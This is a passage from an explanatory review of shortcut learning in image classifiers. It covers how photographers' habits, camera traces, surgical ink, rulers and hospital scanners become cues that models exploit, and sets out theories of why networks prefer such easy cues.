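| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% |

The two columns don't cover the same classes. ImageNet's score includes all its dog breeds, for example, while ObjectNet's covers only household objects, so a higher ObjectNet score doesn't mean that unusual views have become easier than usual ones. The models also name objects differently from the 2019 classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 29% to 88%.

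The small models score lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the larger ones score higher on ObjectNet. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger models in the table also receive more detailed pictures. In the largest Perception Encoder, further training that included 22 million captioned videos raised the ObjectNet score by 1.1 points and the ImageNet score by 0.2. Videos often show an object from several sides while somebody uses it, which might explain the larger gain on ObjectNet, though the new captions could also have helped.

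ObjectNet varies the rooms in which objects are photographed, but not the kinds of household. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial recognition services on household items from around the world and found that the services did worse on items from countries with low household incomes. They attributed this partly to differences in the objects, such as dish soap, and partly to settings that are rare in web photographs, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. Choosing rooms at random can reproduce these unusual settings, but it doesn't add unfamiliar kinds of soap, because workers photograph only what they own.

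### Objects in unusual poses

A photograph of a chair lying on a kitchen floor differs from an ordinary chair photograph in several ways at once. To test rotation alone, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object without a background. They generated 180 random rotations of each object and ran them through EfficientNet, the classifier that had done best at this task in an earlier comparison. For each object, they chose one rotation that EfficientNet classified correctly and, if there was one, a rotation that it misclassified. Adding the upright views brought the total to 147 pictures.

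Twenty-four people chose between two names for the object in each picture, so guessing would be right half the time. The wrong name was one of EfficientNet's top predictions. In one round, half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise that interrupts further visual processing. In another round, they could look for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average.

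| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

All five classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain their errors. The choice of pictures did put them at a disadvantage, because almost half of the rotated views were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had failed to recognise. But on the rotated views that EfficientNet recognised, the five classifiers still averaged only 80.0%, while people without a time limit were nearly perfect.

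People given 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this by comparing how often two viewers were right or wrong on the same pictures with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Here p_i and p_j are the two viewers' accuracies, and c_obs is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would match on 58% of pictures by chance. If they match on 79%, κ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. For example, the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised the overall shape. The classifiers' errors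 may be alike partly because EfficientNet was used to pick the pictures, and networks that share its weaknesses would fail on the same ones.

The results for short viewing times also complicate the link to photographers' habits. People also see most chairs upright, and they have trouble with the same kind of rotated view at a glance. They can overcome this with more time, whereas these classifiers do a fixed amount of processing per picture. Training data does seem to matter, though. Abbas and Deny (2023) found in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* that networks trained on very large datasets did much better than others. The best, trained on Google's JFT-300M dataset, lost only 14.5% in accuracy on unusual poses.

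The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, *Rotated, but How Far?* tested whether vision-language models can judge a rotation, which is a different skill from naming a rotated object. Nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned, but 39.2% at estimating roughly how far. On the second task, guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 88.9%. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern.

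### Where the object is in the frame

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle. ObjectNet keeps this habit, because its workers centred most of the objects.

An object's position in a picture can affect the output of a convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, even though the network applies the same small detectors across the whole picture. When the object moves, the detectors' responses move with it, but most of these networks discard the responses at some positions to save computation. Suppose a detector's responses along a row of pixels are 0, 0, 1, 0, and the network keeps the first and third, which are 0 and 1. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 1, and the network keeps 0 and 0, so the detection is lost. Responses in real networks usually spread over several pixels, so the effect is less drastic.

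In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2019) identify this loss of positions as one reason a small shift or change of size can alter a classifier's output. They also argue that training on shifted copies of the pictures doesn't fully solve the problem, because networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble typical training photographs. If photographers nearly always centre and frame a subject the same way, a network has few other compositions to learn from.

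### How people appear in the frame

Composition can also become a cue for a label when photographers compose pictures of some subjects differently from others. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for such differences between pictures of people labelled "female" and "male" in COCO and OpenImages. The labels record how annotators saw the people, not how the people describe themselves. COCO's labels come from the words in its captions.

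Meister and colleagues hid different parts of the pictures and trained a new classifier on each version to predict the label. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random pair of pictures, one from each group, in the right order, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier received (COCO) | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person's filled-in outline | 74.8% |
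| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
| A plain rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the picture | 58.0% |
| The position of the person's centre | 51.5% |

A person's pose and size in the picture help predict whether they are labelled "male" or "female", but position alone barely does. In COCO's training set, people labelled "female" fill 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled "male". The poses that the classifier most strongly associated with "male" were smaller and in motion, as in sport, while those it most strongly associated with "female" were larger and still. Meister and colleagues suggest that colour also helps predict the label because many pictures of men show grassy sports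 fields and many pictures of women are close-ups.

A classifier trained on COCO's rectangles also scored 63.2% on OpenImages, so the difference isn't specific to one dataset. But like the dataset-guessing experiments, these scores don't show that a model trained for another purpose, such as writing captions, uses these cues.

The cues are also hard to remove. Meister and colleagues found that when an automatic method blanked out the parts of pictures that reveal gender, 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background.

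### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image encoders. They changed the compression, sharpening or size of ImageNet pictures, then trained a simple classifier to recover the setting from only the numbers the encoder produced for each picture. For encoders trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80% for each type of change. Guessing would give 17% for the six levels of compression and 33% for the three levels of sharpening or resizing.

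To test for traces of the camera, the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the device and its settings. They covered the middle 95% of each picture to keep a classifier from identifying the camera by the subject, which might be possible if, for instance, bird photographers favour certain brands. From what remained, the classifier identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained with captions, and more than 30% with some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time.

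These traces can affect recognition. Ramos and colleagues had a program label each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Giving the test picture's compression level only to training pictures of the correct class favoured the right answer. Giving it only to those of the other classes sharply reduced accuracy for some encoders. Assigning compression levels at random made little difference. Compression therefore matters mainly when it correlates with the class, as it could if one website supplied most of the pictures of an object.

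They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether encoders could match the two pictures of each subject. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the wrong choices came from the other type of camera, but their accuracy fell below 85% when the wrong choices came from the same type of camera as the picture being matched. For these encoders, two pictures from the same type of camera were sometimes more similar than two pictures of the same subject.

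### Five phones and a shampoo bottle

Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, show what happens when each camera is used for only one class. The task was to identify which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle, using tiny differences in the printed batch code that even trained experts find hard to see. Four people took 3,090 pictures of bottles from both manufacturers, in the same room, with five kinds of phone. The researchers trained five networks on different selections of these pictures and tested them on a balanced set.

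| Training pictures | Accuracy of ResNet-34 | Range over the five networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both manufacturers, all five phones | 97.4% | 92.9–97.9% |
| Both manufacturers, two phones | 95.7% | 89.3–95.7% |
| Two phones for one manufacturer, two others for the other | 50.5% | 50.5–57.3% |

When the training pictures of the two manufacturers' bottles were taken with separate phones, the networks did little better than guessing. ResNet-34 assigned almost every test picture to the manufacturer whose bottles had been photographed with the same phone in training. On pictures from the fifth phone, which was not used in training, it was right 54% of the time. Jackson and colleagues changed only the training pictures, so this is a clear case of a network using a cue instead of the object. The networks trained on pictures from two phones did well on pictures from the other three, so using many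 phones mattered less than photographing both kinds of bottle with each one. Hospitals can create the same problem if they scan patients with and without a disease on different machines.

The networks probably recognised the phones from fine detail, perhaps left by the phones' own image processing. When Jackson and colleagues reduced the pictures to black-and-white shapes, the networks could no longer identify the phone, though they couldn't identify the manufacturer either. The shapes would have kept any lens distortion, so the networks are unlikely to have relied on it.

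### Recognition from a blank corner

A picture can contain such traces even in parts that look blank. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which Dhar and Shamir (2021) cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch from a blank part of each picture and trained networks on the patches alone. For Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, a network identified the person from the corner of the background 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance. For Kvasir, a set of pictures from inside the digestive tract, accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

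A high score on Yale Faces B doesn't by itself show that a network recognises faces, since the corner is enough to classify most of the pictures. A network given the whole portrait might still rely on the face.

The effect is much stronger in datasets of photos that researchers took under controlled conditions than in web collections such as ImageNet. One likely reason is that a researcher often photographs everything in one class in a single session, with the same lighting and camera settings, whereas web pictures of a class come from many photographers.

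## Rulers, ink marks and scanners in medical images

A dermatologist worried about a mole may place a small ruler beside it to record its size, or mark it in ink for a biopsy. Hospital staff bring a portable X-ray machine to the bedside when a patient is too unstable to move. These habits depend on an expert's opinion of the case, unlike the angler's pose with a fish or the 10:10 setting in watch photos. *CAMEO* (2026) notes that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler in the image therefore reveals part of the clinician's diagnosis, and a model can score well by relying on it.

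The best-known example comes from Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford, whose team trained a network on nearly 130,000 pictures of skin disease. The network classified lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, Novoa explained that the network was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the picture contained a ruler, because lesions photographed with rulers in the dataset were more often malignant, but gave no figures. The usual citation for this observation is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short reply to two letters in a journal, not an experiment.

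### The same moles with and without marks

Two later experiments tested such marks directly. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues studied a network that European regulators had approved as a medical device. They photographed 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens for skin, then marked the skin with violet surgical ink and photographed the lesions again. For a third set, they cropped the ink out of the pictures.

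| Pictures | Melanomas recognised (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 97.2% |

Specificity is the share of harmless moles that the network correctly identifies as harmless. Since the lesions were the same, the ink almost certainly caused the extra false alarms, so the network failed the cue-only test. It passed the cue-absent test, because it recognised all but one of the melanomas in the pictures without ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training. Ink can't explain why the network did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones. Cropping also removes the rest of the surroundings and enlarges the lesion, as it did in Borji's test on household objects.

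To test the effect of rulers, Winkler, Sies and colleagues later digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions. Without a scale bar, the network's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so with the worst one the network flagged every harmless mole. The other two made no significant difference. The network may have learned the look of particular scale bars that were common in its training pictures. If so, a test with only one brand of ruler could easily miss the problem.

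Such marks are common in public data too. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found ruler marks in 3,445 and ink in 621 of the 25,331 pictures in ISIC 2019, a standard collection for training skin classifiers. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives a weak correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in this collection, based on a different set of annotations with only 260 ruler pictures.

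Other things in the picture can make a model favour a harmless diagnosis. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined a melanoma classifier and found that it used units for blue plasters and reddened skin strongly for "other", and a unit for scale bars slightly more for "melanoma". A model that treats plasters or reddened skin as evidence against melanoma can miss a cancer. *From What to How* (2025) tested a melanoma detector built on CLIP by adding a red tint to test pictures. The share of melanomas it recognised fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

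### Recognising the hospital from an X-ray

With chest X-rays, the cue is often where staff took the picture. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested them on new X-rays from the same hospitals and from elsewhere, including a group of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, the ranking score that Neuhaus and colleagues also used. Here it is the share of pairs, each with one X-ray showing pneumonia and one without, in which the network scores the pneumonia X-ray higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

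| Training hospitals | AUC inside the training hospitals | AUC outside them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The network scored 0.931 on the mixture of X-rays from both hospitals, but when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to predict the disease.

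The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Imagine a model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let a be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other X-rays that do. If ties count as half, then

$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

In the full data, a is about 0.91 and b about 0.20, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test set, well above the AUC the real networks achieved within either hospital.

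Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it didn't need them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, much as a blank corner was enough in some of the photographic datasets.

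The same thing happened within one hospital, Mount Sinai, where a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set by whether they came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later discovered that the wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so these differences between the images could also help a network predict the disease.

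Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia was high partly because most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients whom staff judged too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling also raised the rate, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

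To isolate the effect of the difference in rates, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
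| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

An uneven distribution made the networks look much better in the training hospitals and gave them no advantage in Indiana. It may have made them worse there, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letter in the corner

In early 2020, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so an image's source perfectly matched its diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector with 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. The network did very well on new X-rays from these sources, but lost half its predictive performance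 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on the Spanish X-rays. One research team had published both the positive and negative pictures, which came from the same region. This network also did well on its own sources and badly on the others, and simpler networks did not close the gap. Patients can test positive for COVID-19 and have clear lungs, which could have made the Spanish pictures harder to classify, but the gap remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

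To find out what the network was using, the researchers swapped the laterality markers, the letters or tokens that show which side is which, between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive X-ray's log-odds fell by 5.63. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, one at a time, and these swaps seldom had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the positive X-rays, and the log-odds rose by 6.57. These are single examples, so we can't infer from them how much the markers matter on average.

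Most of this comes from how the researchers assembled the data, and clinical judgement may have had little to do with it. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, which describes another detector that relied on the letter "R", suggests one way patient care could have contributed. Patients with COVID-19 often lay face down to help them breathe, which made it easier for staff to put the letter on the detector plate than on the patient. Nobody tested this explanation, and the letter could also reflect newer machines or the customs of a hard-hit region.

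### Tests of newer medical models

Recent medical models learn from large collections of X-rays and written reports, but they still seem to rely on clinical cues. Researchers often test this with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a chest drain that then shows up in later X-rays. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that match X-rays to text. Five of them scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher at detecting pneumothorax in patients with drains than in those without, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another dataset, so its result is little evidence of robustness.

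In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of the MedCLIP model. Its AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. The gap was much larger for an earlier network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, which scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues' counts suggest that they compared patients with and without pneumothorax within each group. If everyone in a group has a drain, the drain can't help a model tell which of them have a pneumothorax. A harder test would mix patients who have an untreated pneumothorax with patients who have a drain for another reason. It would also need better drain labels. Software had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and when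 Pedersen and colleagues checked five of these images, they found drains in three that the software had labelled as having none.

*RoentMod* (2025) examined a different kind of cue by using an image generator to add one disease to healthy X-rays. Every model tested also changed its estimates for other diseases. Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, did this least, while ElixrB, another model, did it strongly. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, because some diseases occur together and the generator may have altered more than the researchers intended.

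General chatbots that accept pictures can have the same weakness. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for visual concepts that raise the score for "malignant" in the open model OpenFlamingo. Two of the strongest were "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots under the skin). Most of the pictures that best matched these concepts showed the purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a biopsy site.

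They then drew purple dots on artificial pictures of plain skin, and the dots raised the model's score for "malignant". On light skin, this effect disappeared once the prompt included a few example pictures with their diagnoses, but it remained on dark skin. A test that used only one prompt or one group of patients could therefore have missed it. On chest X-rays, the model responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which Janizek and colleagues describe as clues that a doctor suspected illness.

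Their method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so they could not use it on commercial models. The cues persist in several recent open models, but these experiments can't show how strongly the best commercial models depend on them.

### Is a clinician's mark fair evidence?

In the hospital that supplied the training data, a model that uses ink marks can be right more often than one that ignores them, because a mole that a dermatologist has inked is more likely to be a melanoma. Radiologists also consider a patient's history when they make a diagnosis, so it may seem odd to call the model's use of such cues a mistake.

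But the ink is informative only under a particular marking routine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the lesions in a hospital are melanomas, and that its dermatologists ink 60% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless lesions. Ink then multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and its absence multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. A model that has learned these ratios and uses no other information about the lesion gives the following estimates.

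| Situation | True risk | Model's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training hospital, inked lesion | 40% | 40% |
| Training hospital, lesion without ink | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Clinic that inks every lesion before photographing it | 10% | 40% |
| Phone app, before any clinician has looked | 10% | 4.7% |

The clinic gets many false alarms. The phone app is more dangerous, because the model treats missing ink as evidence that a dermatologist was not worried, even though no dermatologist has seen the lesion. Zech and colleagues describe the same danger with chest drains. A patient arriving in the emergency department with a collapsed lung has no drain yet, so a model that relies on drains to detect the condition may miss the case in which a diagnosis would help most.

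A model that relies on ink marks adds less information than it seems to, even after a clinician has examined the lesion. A dermatologist who inks a mole and then gets a high score may treat the score as a second opinion, though part of it comes from the ink. If clinicians want a model to take their suspicion into account, they could enter it separately, so that everyone knows when it has influenced the result.

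Testing a model at another hospital will reveal only some of these problems. Doctors in most hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a model that detects the drain could do well almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may generalise and still be of little clinical use. Researchers would have to test it on X-rays taken before treatment to find out whether it can diagnose a collapsed lung.

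## Why training turns a habit into a feature

In the hypothetical hospital where dermatologists inked most melanomas, the model that relied on ink estimated risk correctly. Its estimates were wrong only in places with a different marking routine. Similarly, if anglers hold up most of the tench in a training set, a hand in a photo from that set is good evidence of a tench, and a model that makes full use of its training data will use that evidence.

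Networks often rely on an easy cue more than its reliability justifies. There are several theories of why this happens. Researchers agree less about which of these cues to call "spurious".

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a classifier has to tell tench from everything else, and the two classes are equally common. A hand appears in 70% of the tench photographs and 5% of the others. The classifier's fish-shape detector fires on 90% of the tench photographs and 3% of the others. Within each class, the detector fires equally often with and without a hand.

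A cue's likelihood ratio is its frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other. For a hand it is 0.70/0.05 = 14. The ratios of independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$s = \ln\frac{P(\text{hand cue}\mid\text{tench})}{P(\text{hand cue}\mid\text{other})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{shape cue}\mid\text{tench})}{P(\text{shape cue}\mid\text{other})}, \qquad P(\text{tench}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

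A missing cue counts as evidence too. The absence of a hand contributes ln(0.30/0.95) = −1.15, and a silent detector contributes ln(0.10/0.97) = −2.27.

| In the picture | From the hand | From the fish shape | Sum | Probability of "tench" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand and fish shape | +2.64 | +3.40 | +6.04 | 0.998 |
| Hand only | +2.64 | −2.27 | +0.37 | 0.59 |
| Fish shape only | −1.15 | +3.40 | +2.25 | 0.90 |
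| Neither | −1.15 | −2.27 | −3.42 | 0.03 |

The model answers "tench" for a hand without a fish, and the training data supports that answer. The detector misses one tench in ten, and anglers are holding most of the missed fish, so 59% of the training pictures with a hand and no detected fish do show a tench.

The sum has the same form as a logit, with a weight of 3.79 on the hand, 5.67 on the fish shape and a constant of −3.42. No other rule that uses only these two cues has a lower expected loss, so training on enough pictures should end up near these weights. Adding the hand to the fish shape raises accuracy from 93.5% to 94.6% and cuts the average loss by about a third.

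Now suppose a company puts the model into an app that identifies things, and users hold up whatever they want identified, such as a mushroom or a spanner. Tench look the same as before, and only the way people take pictures has changed. Hands now appear in 70% of the pictures of both classes, so a hand no longer helps to tell the classes apart. For a hand without a fish shape, the correct probability of a tench is now 9%, but the model still gives 59%. It labels 71% of the other objects as tench, and its accuracy drops to 63%. A model that used only the fish shape would still score 93.5%.

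### Why the test score looks fine

The test set is usually a random part of the same collection, so hands appear with tench as often there as in the training set. Out of 1,000 test pictures, the model that uses both cues gets about 54 wrong, and the model that uses only the fish shape gets 65 wrong. A developer who chooses by test score will therefore choose the model that uses both cues, which is the one that fails in the app.

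About 25 of the 1,000 test pictures show a hand with something other than a tench. The model gets every one of them wrong, but they hardly affect the average. A developer could find the problem by scoring pictures with and without hands separately, but would first have to suspect the hands. Separate scoring wouldn't help with the hummingbird, since no other class in ImageNet's training set has pictures of hummingbird feeders.

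*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. A network could have passed the original test by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers call a rule a shortcut if it passes a test drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data.

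The same thing can happen in experiments with animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. More trials in the same maze could not have revealed the mistake as long as each colour kept its own smell.

### When a simple cue beats better ones

In the tench example, the model relies on the hand exactly as much as the training data justify. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a worse case, in which networks trained on a purpose-built dataset relied on a simple cue instead of 49 more reliable ones.

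Each item in the dataset was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. The first number, the simple cue, was clearly positive for one class and clearly negative for the other in 90% of the items. In the remaining 10% it was close to zero and didn't indicate the class, so a rule based on this number alone could be right at most 95% of the time.

Each of the other 49 numbers determined the class perfectly, but its values fell into seven separate stretches that alternated between the two classes. To use such a number, a network has to learn six boundaries instead of one.

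Shah and colleagues trained small networks of six sizes and searched for the best training settings. To find out which of an item's numbers a network used, they shuffled some of those numbers among the test items, which breaks their link to the class.

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary test items | 94.0–94.9% |
| Simple cue shuffled | 49.7–49.8% |
| New networks, trained and tested without the simple cue | 100% |

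Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the other 49 numbers made no real difference. Yet networks of the same sizes learned the complicated numbers perfectly when the data lacked the simple cue, so they had enough capacity and examples. Adding a simple but imperfect cue lowered accuracy by about five points, even on test items from the same source.

The networks also classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training items correctly, more than they could have using the simple cue alone. They had probably memorised many of the items where that cue was uninformative, which would not help them classify new ones.

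Real photographs don't contain features that alternate in seven stretches, so the experiment shows that such a strong preference is possible, not that it is typical. Shah and colleagues came somewhat closer to real images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles, so the preference can be avoided.

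### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect whether a network uses a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training set. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. In the tench example, the percentages give the hand's predictivity, and its availability plays no part because the model receives both cues already extracted.

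To vary the two separately, they generated items from two hidden quantities, a core feature that gave the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable. They spread both over 100 input numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. Even the best possible classifier for this data uses the shortcut to some extent, so they compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that classifier's. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, can range from −1 to +1.

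With enough amplification, networks preferred the less reliable cue. In the case they illustrate, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased, while models without a nonlinear step between input and output showed little bias. They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. The direction of the bias depends on the sign of

$$a_s^2\,\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\,\mu_c^2$$

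where a is a cue's amplification, μ increases with its predictivity, and s and c stand for the shortcut and the core feature. For a shortcut that is right 85% of the time and a core feature that is right 90% of the time, the values of μ are about 1.04 and 1.28. The formula then predicts a bias towards the shortcut once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. It gives the direction of the bias, and a small advantage might have hardly any effect in practice.

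In pictures, a larger cue can be easier for a network to pick up. Hermann and colleagues generated images with a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. An image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. They also used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks relied less on the background when the researchers made the birds larger, removed patches of the background or took away its colour.

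Photographers' and sellers' habits have so much influence partly because they repeat a cue within one class, which makes it predictive, and often make it easy to detect as well. A seller's watermark has the same shape in every picture, and fingertips look much alike from one trophy photograph to the next, while the fish varies in size, angle and lighting. How easy a cue is to detect also depends on the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two horse classifiers that had learned from the same photographs, so the source tag was equally predictive for both, but only one of them relied on it.

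A shortcut's availability is hard to separate completely from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose as the correlation became stronger. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical study, links reliance on a cue to the strength of the correlation, the cue's simplicity and regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.

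### How an easy cue slows the learning of the object

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how learning one cue can hold back another. The usual loss for a picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. The gradient, which determines how far the picture moves the weights, is proportional to 1 − p. Once one cue has brought p close to 1, the picture has almost no further effect on the weights.

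In the tench example, every picture starts with p = 0.5. If the network learns the hand first, p rises to 0.93 for a tench in somebody's hands, and the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.07. These pictures all show a fish, but they now add little to the gradient on the fish-shape weight. Most of that gradient comes from the tench that nobody is holding, which have p = 0.24 and a factor of 0.76. Over the whole training set, the gradient on the fish-shape weight is still about 55% of its initial value.

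If hands appeared in 99% of the tench photographs and 1% of the others, this gradient would fall to about 4% of its initial value. The few exceptions would not make up for the many pictures the network already classifies correctly using the hand. With enough training, the network would still learn the fish's shape, but the training run might end first.

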